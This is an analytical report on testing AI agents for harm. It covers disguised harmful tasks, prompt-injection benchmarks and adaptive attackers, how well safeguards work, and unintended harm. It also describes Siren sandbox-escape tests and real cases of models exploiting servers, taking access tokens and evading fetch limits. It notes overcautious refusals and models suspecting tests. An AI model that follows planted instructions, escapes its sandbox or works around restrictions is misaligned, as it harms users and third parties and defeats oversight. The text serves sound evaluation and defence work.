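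*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 cases in which the agent gets an ordinary-looking job, such as finding out why a program fails a check, and has to fill in what is missing from a file. The individual steps look reasonable, but the agent can complete the job only by doing something harmful, such as leaking data, destroying files or gaining more access than the user should have. The disguises include splitting the harmful goal into small tasks and presenting it as debugging or maintenance.

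The tests used mostly open models inside three harnesses, and six models ran in both OpenClaw and Claude Code. In Claude Code, other companies' models replaced Claude, so the results don't measure how Claude itself behaves. A model judge read the full record and decided whether the agent had done the harm.

| Model | Harm carried out in OpenClaw | Harm carried out in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 70.8% | 82.9% |
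| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.1% | 20.4% |

Feng and colleagues' figures show higher rates in OpenClaw than in Claude Code for only three of the six models, although they describe the rates as consistently higher in OpenClaw. Kimi K2 did almost three times as much harm in OpenClaw, while Kimi K2.5 did considerably more in Claude Code. The harness matters, but neither of the two is safer in general. A developer who changes the harness should repeat the test, even if the model stays the same.

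These rates are probably higher than a typical user's disguised requests would produce, because the team first tried the cases on a similar open model and kept those that its judges considered valid examples of the intended harm. Some cases also hide instructions in files, which is closer to prompt injection than to a user's request. A low rate may mean that a model failed at the task rather than that it was cautious. Even so, rates above 50% for most combinations are strong evidence that these models rarely stop when harm is spread over several plausible steps.

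Outside the laboratory, hackers used the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies in August 2026 after convincing it that a break-in was only a simulation, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The trade site gives this only one sentence, so it's hard to tell how much persuasion the agent needed. But the method is plausible, because Mythos 5 came to believe something similar through its own reasoning during testing.

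Developers have responded to the objection in several ways, including by testing longer conversations. For Opus 5, Anthropic wrote 12 election scenarios in which a simulated user starts with mild requests and gradually asks for more. It ran each scenario 10 times, varying the simulated user and the length of the conversation. Anthropic judged that the model responded appropriately in 91% of these conversations, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Opus 5 declined all 300 prohibited election requests that Anthropic put to it directly. The scenarios and requests weren't matched, but the difference is what one would expect if the objection is right.

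Another answer is to train models to look for the purpose behind a request. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what a document is for before working on it. This would help with the fake accountant, although an employee could lie about the purpose. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it can't check somewhat too readily.

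A more suspicious model also refuses more harmless requests. Opus 5 declined to write reactions to a political debate in the voices of several fictional people because the posts could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. Anthropic counts this as an improvement, but a novelist or a teacher might reasonably disagree. thezvi raises a related doubt about Fable 5.2, whose scores on harmful requests fell slightly, and suspects that the marking scheme often penalized the model for correct responses.

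Developers also rely on protections outside the model. A classifier can catch a harmful request that the model accepts, and Anthropic gives the least restricted versions only to people it has vetted. However, a classifier that examines one action at a time can miss a harmful request that is divided into smaller ones, just as the model can. Copying a file is harmless in almost every context, so the classifier would need the employee's earlier requests as well as the current one to catch the misuse.

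Tests that use plainly harmful requests are still worth running. They are easy to repeat, they reveal declines like the one in Opus 5.5, and a model that accepts a plainly harmful request is unlikely to refuse a disguised one. Their scores are best read as an upper limit on how often the agent would refuse a user who tried to hide the purpose of a request.

Anthropic's published election scenarios test gradual escalation in conversation, and its desktop test gives an agent real tools, but no reported version of the desktop test has the user escalate. Requests spread over several days are even harder to catch. If the employee asks for the spreadsheet on Monday and opens a new session on Tuesday to have it emailed, an agent with no memory of Monday has little reason to object. The company running the service could connect the two requests only if it kept records of both sessions and reviewed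 them together.

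## Testing whether hidden instructions can take over the agent

Injection tests pair an honest user's task with a harmful instruction from an outsider. To pass, the agent must ignore the instruction and still finish the task.

### Setting up an attack

A tester needs an ordinary task, a planted instruction such as the one in the plumber's message, and a way to check whether the agent followed the instruction.

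Testers learn little from a run in which the agent never sees the hidden instruction, so some start the run on the page that contains the attack. In its February 2026 browser tests, Anthropic let the agent navigate on its own and counted only the attacks the agent had viewed. By July, Anthropic was choosing test environments in which the agent always saw the attack.

If a model judges whether an attack succeeded, it has to read the record of the run, including the planted text, so the attack might mislead the judge as well as the agent. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses code for this check instead.

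Anthropic points out that text planted on a single public page can reach every agent that reads the page, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target. The danger is greatest when an agent can both read private data and act for its user, as the letting agency's agent can.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The simplest test replays a fixed set of known attacks. It is easy to repeat and tests every model on the same attacks, but a model can learn to resist those and still be vulnerable to new ones. An adaptive attacker revises its attacks after seeing how the target behaves. For example, if the agent ignores a direct order, the attacker might disguise the order as part of the user's task.

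In *The attacker moves second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues argue for testing with adaptive attacks. They report that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security.

Anthropic, for example, tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and ideas from human attackers. Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on resisted every attack in the desktop version of this test, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published results for both attackers from tests run without any protections outside the model.

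| Model | Original attacker: 1 attempt | Original attacker: 200 attempts | Stronger attacker: 1 attempt | Stronger attacker: 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, thinking on | 0% | 0% | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, thinking off | 0.71% | 28.6% | 35.4% | 85.7% |
| Opus 4.6, thinking on | 0% | 0% | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, thinking off | 0.29% | 7.14% | 20.0% | 85.7% |

The columns for 200 attempts give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. With thinking on, Opus 4.6's result rose from 0% to 78.6% though the model hadn't changed, so the earlier 0% showed only that one particular attacker couldn't take it over.

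In coding work, attacks on Opus 4.6 also succeeded 0% of the time, with or without thinking. By July, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts against the later Opus 4.8 with thinking on, and in 17.44% with thinking off. We can't tell from these results whether Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable or the attacker had improved.

Adaptive tests differ in how closely the attacker studies its target. In the July coding test, the attacker practised on earlier models, and Anthropic then used it against the new ones in the same 40 scenarios. The attacker might have done better against Opus 5 if it had practised on that model.

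In other ways these tests are harder on the agent than real use. The attacker practises on the exact scenarios in the test and gets up to 200 attempts at each. A stranger usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic therefore expects lower success rates in real use. That seems right for a stranger who writes to the letting agency once, but a determined criminal could buy the same product and practise on it first.

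### From a web page to the desktop

Many injection tests cover only a browser or only a desktop, but an attack can cross from one to the other. For example, a forum comment can lead the agent to delete a local folder. Liao and colleagues built RedTeamCUA to test such attacks. It connects the browser on OSWorld's test desktop to private copies of a discussion forum, a file-sharing service and a workplace chat, so neither the attack nor the damage can reach real people.

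The attacker in RedTeamCUA can write only in forum comments, chat messages and shared files, as an ordinary visitor could. It can't redesign the page or see what the user asked for, so it has to guess what visitors to that page are likely to want, and the test assumes that the guess is right.

The benchmark combines nine ordinary jobs, such as installing a program with help from a forum, with 24 harmful goals. The goals cover leaking local files, damaging data or settings, and making the computer unusable, for instance by filling its disk. Each of the 216 combinations comes in four versions, for a total of 864 tests, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the planted instruction can be in plain language or code.

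In the main experiment, Liao and colleagues placed the agent directly on the page containing the attack. They ran each test three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of the tests on GPT-4o, 42.9% on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% on Operator.

Operator's low attack success rate depended heavily on the assumption that its user would stop the attack if Operator asked for confirmation or warned of a suspected injection. When the researchers instead assumed an inattentive user who approves everything, the rate rose to 30.9%.

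Agents also tried to obey planted instructions much more often than they succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never leaked local files through the forum or the file-sharing service, but a model judge found that it tried in about half of those tests. It tried in 82% of the workplace chat tests and succeeded in 27%. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that sending a file is more natural in a chat. In most of these attempts, only the agent's lack of skill would have protected the letting agency's tenants.

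Liao and colleagues then took 50 of the most successful attacks and had agents start each job from the beginning, so the agents had to find their own way to the page. These are the outcomes for five agents.

| Agent | Attack succeeded | Agent recognised the attack | Agent ignored it | Agent got lost or couldn't complete the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, inattentive user | 21 of 50 | 0 | 16 | 13 |
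| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 | 0 | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Attacks had the same success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, but they failed for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got lost or fumbled the attack in 22 runs and ignored it in only three. Opus 4.6 never got lost. It recognised half the attacks and carried out the other half. Opus 4.5, which had most of Opus 4.6's skill but was much less likely to recognise an attack, did worst, with an attack success rate of 83%. Improving an agent's ability to use a computer without improving its resistance to attacks can therefore make it more dangerous to its user.

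These percentages are far higher than an average attack would achieve, because the researchers chose tasks on which attacks had already worked well. But the attacks didn't make the agents any worse at the user's own job, so a user who checked only whether the program had been installed might not have noticed anything wrong.

Attacks worked less often when the user's request was detailed, perhaps because the agent had less to look up. Giving the agent an accessibility tree also made attacks less successful, but could make the agent worse at ordinary tasks.

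### A shared set of attacks

Anthropic's published Shade results cover only Claude models. To compare models from different developers, testers need attacks they can run against all of them. Gray Swan's shared Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark provides such attacks.

It replaced the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark in Anthropic's cards, on which Claude models all scored near the maximum. It has more varied and realistic scenarios, includes work on a graphical desktop, and shows differences between models after fewer attempts.

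Contestants looked for attacks against leading models in 28 scenarios covering coding, desktop work and other tool use. An attack had to make the agent do something irreversible, such as sending private data to an outsider, destroying files or making a payment. The benchmark's builders removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. Contestants had adapted these attacks to their targets, but the finished benchmark is a fixed set.

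Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at resisting hidden instructions. An attacker had a 3.1% chance of succeeding with a single attempt against Sol, which is higher than the chance of succeeding with 15 attempts against Opus 5.

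A competitor made these measurements, but a tenfold difference is too large to dismiss as an effect of the test set-up, particularly since the competitors' models may have had extra protections that Claude lacked.

The source of the attacks can also distort comparisons. Anthropic warns that its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model was a target in the contest that produced the attacks. Contestants had already found attacks that worked on it, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with a model they had never attacked.

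Opus 5's 2.0% is also so close to zero that this benchmark, like the one it replaced, may soon be unable to distinguish successive Claude models. A determined attacker would still have many new ideas to try at that point.

### Counting attempts and scenarios

In the desktop test of Opus 5, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. With thinking on and no protections outside the model, 0.54% of the attempts (about 15) succeeded.

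Suppose that every attempt had had the same chance of success, p, whatever the scenario and whatever had happened before. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would then be

1 − (1 − p)^200

With p = 0.0054, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 66%, so the attacker would be expected to succeed at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios. It succeeded in only one, so all of the roughly 15 successes came from the same 200 attempts.

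The 0.54% average therefore describes none of the scenarios. In the vulnerable one, about 7.5% of attempts worked. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within nine attempts. In the other 13, nothing worked in 200 attempts. If 10,000 agents each met one such attack, we would expect 54 successful attacks based on the average. But there might be 750 if all the agents were in situations like the vulnerable one, and few or none if they were all in situations like the other 13.

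Successful attacks cluster for at least two reasons. Some situations are harder for the model to judge, perhaps because the planted instruction resembles a normal part of the job. An adaptive attacker also tends to repeat what works, so finding one successful attack can lead to a dozen similar ones.

The number of affected scenarios isn't enough by itself either, because a scenario counts the same whether one of 200 attempts succeeds or all 200 do. The number also usually rises with the number of attempts the tester allows, so a developer can make a product look safer by allowing 10 attempts instead of 200.

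Similar attack success rates can hide large differences in how many scenarios are vulnerable. With thinking on, 0.56% of coding attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, almost the same rate as on the desktop. But the coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, compared with one in 14 on the desktop. Fixing a single weakness might remove the desktop problem entirely, while the coding attacks probably exploit several weaknesses.

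Older results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within 10 attempts, and 63% within 100. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate is therefore reasonably accurate for a few attempts but greatly overestimates the success rate for many.

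The July results with thinking on and no outside protections include both counts for coding, desktop and browser work. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and on the desktop, and 10 in the browser.

| Model | Coding: attempts | Coding: scenarios | Desktop: attempts | Desktop: scenarios | Browser: attempts | Browser: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13/40 | 0.54% | 1/14 | 3.70% | 11/129 |
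| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23/40 | 7.14% | 7/14 | 31.5% | 81/129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7/40 | 2.25% | 4/14 | 0.93% | 9/129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8/40 | 0.82% | 4/14 | 29.7% | 71/129 |

Models that resisted attacks well in one kind of work did not always do so in another. Mythos 5 was among the most resistant in coding and on the desktop, yet attacks on it worked in more than half of the browser scenarios. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four in the browser but not on the desktop. A model that does well in coding therefore still needs a browser test. Anthropic used different attackers and scenarios for the three tests, so we can't conclude from comparing the columns that browsing is more dangerous in itself.

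Thinking has no consistent effect on vulnerability to hidden instructions. In coding, Opus 4.8 was more than twice as vulnerable with thinking off. In the browser, it was more vulnerable with thinking on, with 31.5% of attempts succeeding compared with 17.8% when thinking was off. Customers can often choose this setting, so a developer needs to test both.

Desktop results have improved greatly since February. The stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of scenarios, which matches 11 of 14, and against Opus 5 in one scenario. Anthropic had said it would keep using the stronger attacker, so the two results are probably comparable, though some of the gain may come from new models learning to resist attacks like Shade's.

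### What safeguards add

Anthropic's main safeguard against injection is a set of probes that flag text the agent has just read if it looks like a planted instruction. Some Anthropic products also offer "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. To stop the injection in the plumber's message, a probe would have to flag the suspicious paragraph, or the classifier would have to block the agent from attaching the tenant folder.

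The browser test has 129 scenarios that Anthropic kept out of the model's training, with attacks by professional red-teamers. The models ran inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product. With thinking on and no safeguards, 3.70% of attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, across 11 scenarios. With auto mode's safeguards on, none succeeded. The safeguards also cut the number of vulnerable scenarios from 81 to one for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to none for Mythos 5.

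The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on this result, and also cites OpenAI's admission in December that injection may never be fully solved. The result of zero applies to auto mode, which adds a classifier to the probes Claude Cowork always uses. Customers who leave auto mode off don't have the classifier, and Anthropic gives no browser result for probes alone.

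Probes alone did much less in the other tests. In coding with thinking on, they reduced the number of vulnerable scenarios for Opus 5 from 13 to four. On the desktop, they cut its attack success rate per attempt from 0.54% to 0.25%, but one scenario remained vulnerable. For Opus 4.8 on the desktop, the rate fell only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from seven to eight. The probes are unlikely to have caused the extra one, because the attacker varies from run to run and a single successful attempt is enough for a scenario to count as vulnerable.

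Two layers work best when they fail for different reasons. If each missed one attack in 10 and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 100 would get past both. Anthropic designed auto mode with this in mind, with one layer checking what comes in and the other checking what goes out. But both layers may miss the same attacks. An attack that looks like a normal business request and asks for a normal action, such as sending a document to the person who asked for it, is hard for either layer to detect.

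The lesson about fixed attacks also applies to safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers could revise their browser attacks against auto mode. If they designed the attacks only against the model, the zero result is weaker than it looks, because a real attacker would face the model and auto mode together and adjust to both. The browser test also allowed 10 attempts per scenario instead of 200.

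In an earlier browser test that gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic found that its original safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, reducing the attack success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%. An improved version reduced it to 1.4%. Across all four models in that test, the improved version reduced the rates from between 8.0% and 13.8% to between 1.4% and 2.4%.

Defences from outside the big developers have also done badly. Liao and colleagues tried two published detection tools on their 50 high-risk attacks, and the best version caught only 30% of the injections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator (with an inattentive user) still followed about half of the injections when instructed to watch for them and stick to the user's request. An open model from Meta, specially trained to put trusted instructions first, also followed about half.

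A safeguard that blocks too much is also a problem. The February card for Opus 4.6 compares two versions of Anthropic's browser safeguards. The newer version raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use, but the number of scenarios in which attacks got through, out of 389, rose from one to three for Opus 4.6, from four to six for Opus 4.5, and from six to eight for Sonnet 4.5. An increase of two could be chance for any one model, but all three had the same increase, so the newer version may be slightly easier to get past. Anthropic was probably still right to switch, because people who see constant false alarms tend to approve everything, and Operator's results with an inattentive user show why that is dangerous.

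### Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5, released in September, as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. The system card makes a slightly weaker claim, that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reports.

According to Help Net Security, the smaller Haiku 5.5 resisted adaptive attackers about as well as Anthropic's leading models in coding and desktop work. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. From the adaptive results alone, a buyer could reasonably have concluded that the cheaper model was as safe as the expensive ones for desktop work. There is a case for running both kinds of test, since Gray Swan's fixed set, with its different scenarios and human attackers, showed a difference that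 the adaptive Shade tests did not.

Directly after the good injection results in the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions. This weakness should have lowered the injection scores if the tests covered every way such instructions can reach the model, but it didn't. At least some of the risk therefore probably lies outside those tests. A company that plans to let Opus 5.5 read strangers' mail should test the model with the company's own tools, standing instructions and the kinds of messages it receives.

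## Testing for harm when nobody intends it

A computer-use agent can cause harm even when nobody has made a harmful request or planted a malicious instruction. For example, an agent working for a letting agency might send a tenant the entire folder containing her lease instead of the lease alone. The danger appears only when the agent opens the folder and has to notice that it also contains other people's bank details.

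To test for unintended harm, researchers write harmless requests, set up the computer so that at least one way of carrying them out does damage, and check what the agent does. If there is also a safe way to finish, an agent that causes damage has made an avoidable mistake. If there isn't, the agent can pass only by stopping and leaving the user's job undone, and people may reasonably disagree about when an assistant should do that.

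### Ordinary requests with a hazard in the way

In April 2026, Ding and colleagues introduced OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 tasks on OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop. Every task starts with a request that looks like normal work. Two experts wrote the tasks by hand, and the project took more than 1,000 hours of expert time.

The tasks cover 12 categories of harm and two kinds of threat. In 159 of them, the hazard is already in the environment. For example, the link the user supplies may lead to a phishing page, or a pop-up may show a misleading message tailored to the task. In the other 141, everything looks normal and the agent's own work causes the harm, as when it forwards a document containing passwords to someone outside the company.

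The first group doesn't fit "unintended harm" well, because somebody built the phishing page. The pop-ups are especially close to prompt injection. The second group is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often an agent does damage without any outsider's involvement.

| Agent | Hazard in the environment (159 tasks) | Harm from the agent's own work (141 tasks) | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
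| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet directing a second copy of itself | 93.1% | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5 directing Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B, an open model | 98.7% | 96.5% | 97.7% |

A task counts as harmful here if at least one of its three runs was harmful, so Sonnet's 73% could mean that as few as 24% of its individual runs were harmful. The models are also several releases old.

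The open models never refused a task. The Claude models sometimes did, mostly within the first few steps, but rarely reconsidered after that. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the requests to state a malicious purpose, harm fell substantially, so the models evidently had some relevant caution that innocent requests didn't trigger. Adding a safety reminder to the agent's standing instructions gave only limited protection.

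In the multi-agent set-up, one model plans the job and hands small pieces to another, which carries them out. The second model might be told to open a file and later to attach it to a message, without being given the user's goal. Sonnet couldn't infer that goal even when given all the pieces together. Divided requests create the same difficulty in refusal tests, except that here the product divides the request and the user is honest.

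Some of the increase from 73.0% to 92.7% may be due to a higher step limit. Sonnet had 15 steps per task when it worked alone, while the pair had up to 25, which gave the pair more time to reach the harmful part.

An agent can finish some OS-BLIND tasks safely, for example by rejecting a pop-up and carrying on. But if the task is to enter details on a page that turns out to be a phishing site, the agent can pass only by stopping before it types them in. The benchmark measures refusals and harm, but not whether the agent finished the user's work.

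Six agents caused harm on average 3.8 times as often in OS-BLIND as in OS-Harm, which includes a set of tasks on the model's own misbehaviour.

### Tasks that an agent can finish safely

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan designed OSGuard, published in June 2026, so that every task could be completed safely. They began with 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent could already complete. They left the instructions unchanged but altered the computer, adding things like decoy files, conflicting documents and protected settings. Each of the resulting 45 tasks had a tempting unsafe shortcut, often easier than the safe route.

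Suppose the letting agency asks its agent to move last year's leases into an archive folder. A tester could put a different lease with the same file name in the archive beforehand. The agent could then rename one of the files or overwrite the signed lease already there. A check that looked only for the moved leases in the archive would pass either way.

OSGuard's agent completed all 45 tasks, 28 of them safely (62.2%) and 17 unsafely (37.8%), so it would have scored 100% on OSWorld's ordinary success test. The hazards included deleting or overwriting files, making edits or permissions too broad, and working outside the task's scope.

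A second part of OSGuard tests guardrails, which are models that review an agent's next action before it runs. The guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current screen and one proposed action, and must label the action as allowed, unrelated to the job, or unsafe. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan collected 324 such actions, and people labelled them using only the information the guardrail would have.

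Many of the unsafe actions came from interrupted runs. The researchers stopped an agent after two or four steps and had a model invent a new, unsafe task that could start from that screen. The guardrail then had to judge the first step of that task. Another 58 actions came from complete runs of the 45 modified tasks.

The best guardrail labelled 79.9% of the actions correctly, about twice the score it would have got by labelling every action unsafe. It did much worse on the 58 actions from the modified tasks, probably because an agent's real mistake tends to look like progress on the job, whereas an action from an invented task looks out of place.

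The full runs support this explanation. With the best guardrail switched on, unsafe completions fell only from 17 of 45 tasks (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), a difference that could easily be chance. The number of safe completions stayed the same, so the net effect was to turn two damaging runs into unfinished ones. A developer who had tested the guardrail only on single actions would have expected it to help far more.

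### Searching for requests that go wrong

People thought up the hazards in OS-BLIND and OSGuard. Rare failures are easy to miss this way, because nobody can list every request an agent will get. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such failures with a system called AutoElicit.

AutoElicit takes an OSWorld task and records the starting screen and a normal run. A language model then proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and a small change to the wording of the request, such as leaving out a detail, that would make the harm more likely. An agent attempts the reworded task. The system evaluates the run and keeps revising the wording based on what the agent did, checking each time that the request is still realistic and harmless.

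In one example, a user wants a restricted account on a computer that people log in to remotely. The agent needs to change the login settings for that account only, but it switches on password logins for everyone, which makes the whole machine easier to break into. The user had not asked for this, and the computer contained no instructions to do it.

Jones and colleagues produced 361 starting points of this kind, each with a target harm and a first rewording. The search eventually led Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause harm for up to 72.5% of the starting points for operating-system tasks and 60.8% of those for tasks across several applications. People confirmed 117 of the successful rewordings, which also caused harm when the researchers gave them to other leading agents.

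The percentages measure how often a persistent search succeeds. An ordinary user types a request once and isn't looking for wording that makes the agent fail, so the rate in normal use should be much lower. AutoElicit is more useful for the failures it finds than for these percentages, since a developer can train against those failures or add them to a fixed test.

In the login example, the agent could have finished safely by changing the settings for one account. The requirement that requests stay harmless and realistic makes a safe route likely in the other tasks too, but doesn't guarantee one.

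AutoElicit also leaves out some harm that users would care about. Jones and colleagues exclude general mistakes, such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save, because they expect more skilled agents to stop making them. They count a run only if the agent's reasoning shows that it was working towards the harmful result, and they acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what an agent is working towards. The email that Operator sent to the wrong person might not count under their definition, even though the recipient would still have read it.

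### Asking first and avoiding destructive actions

In OpenAI's confirmation test, where Operator's rate rose from 92% to 94%, the newer model asked before every financial transaction in the set.

The remaining 6% matters less if it consists of minor steps, and the result for payments suggests that the agent was most reliable where a mistake would cost money. But the test doesn't penalise needless requests for confirmation, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% and teach its user to approve everything. A confirmation also helps only if it shows the user the mistake. If the letting agency's agent has attached the wrong folder and asks, "Shall I send the lease to Ms Jones?", the user can honestly say yes, because the question doesn't mention the attachment.

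OpenAI's more recent tests of whether agents obey warnings and restrictions come closer to checking for the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent can ask before each purchase and still open folders it was supposed to leave alone.

Anthropic has tested for destructive actions directly. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a total failure rate of 0.8% on one test, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.5. In another test, set in Claude Code, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. These figures come from runs that used "prefill", where the tester writes the beginning of the model's output and the model continues it.

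Mythos Preview was either almost harmless or destructive about a fifth of the time, depending on the test. The prefilled runs presumably start the model closer to a destructive action, so they are a poor estimate of how often it would take one on its own. They are still useful because an agent 200 steps into a job is also continuing from its earlier actions.

### Siren

An agent can also leave its permitted environment with good intentions. If it can't finish a job with the files it has been given, it may look for others. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside it that would help the model finish.

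The test has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes the tasks as ordinary system administration, some of them impossible to finish without leaving the sandbox. The bait may be a credential, an important file or an imitation of an internet service. The prompts may include urgent wording or instructions to search thoroughly, but they never permit the model to leave. Each sandbox has a flaw that is easy to find, so the test measures whether a model chooses to leave more than whether it can.

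Siren records whether the model looked or reached outside the sandbox, whether it used what it found, and whether that use was "misaligned", meaning that no reasonable reading of the task would allow it. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the agent in a typical misaligned run reads a credential outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, convinced that its task permits this.

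| Model | Looked or reached outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 21% to 32% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not given | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5 | not given | 25.8% |

The sandbox figures in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 are higher, but they cover any use of outside files or credentials, which would include defensible uses.

Anthropic warns that Siren's results don't estimate how often this happens in real use. The scenarios are designed to elicit this behavior, which should raise the rates, and the tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

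The models also often suspected they were being tested. Clubic reports that the four newer models raised this possibility in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the two older ones in 29% and 36%. So the better-behaved models were also more suspicious, and Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion made them careful or whether both traits came from training.

The published numbers limit how much the stated suspicion can explain. Sonnet 5.5 stated suspicion most often, in 67% of its runs. Even if all its misaligned runs had been among the other 33%, the misalignment rate there would have been below 5%, well under the 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the scenarios that raised no suspicion may have been less tempting.

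Anthropic's researchers can only partly explain the improvement. O'Rahilly told Wired that new training against breaking rules could be a main reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Infobae reports that the company doesn't think this fully explains Mythos 5.2's result. If Anthropic doesn't know why a model improved, it has less reason to expect the next one to behave as well.

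When the researchers described the sandbox in the models' standing instructions and added six rules, such as not using credentials unrelated to the task, the models reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. The newer models then did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, which suggests that much of their reaching outside had come from not being told where the boundary was. Mythos 5 still did so in almost a quarter of scenarios.

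### Unintended actions that Anthropic found on real websites

Siren is an artificial trap, but Anthropic's models have behaved similarly during other work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

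In one of several cases that Search Engine Journal describes, Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool during an evaluation. It found a script on the server that would return any file, had the script return its own code, and discovered a flaw that let it run commands. It then used the server to finish the calculations it had been trying to do.

In another evaluation, Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. The data was public but normally cost money. The models that used link shorteners did so for convenience, but they weakened a safeguard, because Anthropic limits the length of web addresses partly to block injection attacks.

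Most of these cases are what Anthropic calls persistence, where the model works around an obstacle when it should have stopped and told the user. Each agent had a safe option, though often that option was just to report that the job couldn't be done.

Some of the form submissions were closer to ordinary mistakes. An unreleased research model filled in a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A test that counts only deliberate harm, as AutoElicit does, would miss these submissions, even though the forms would still have gone to the government.

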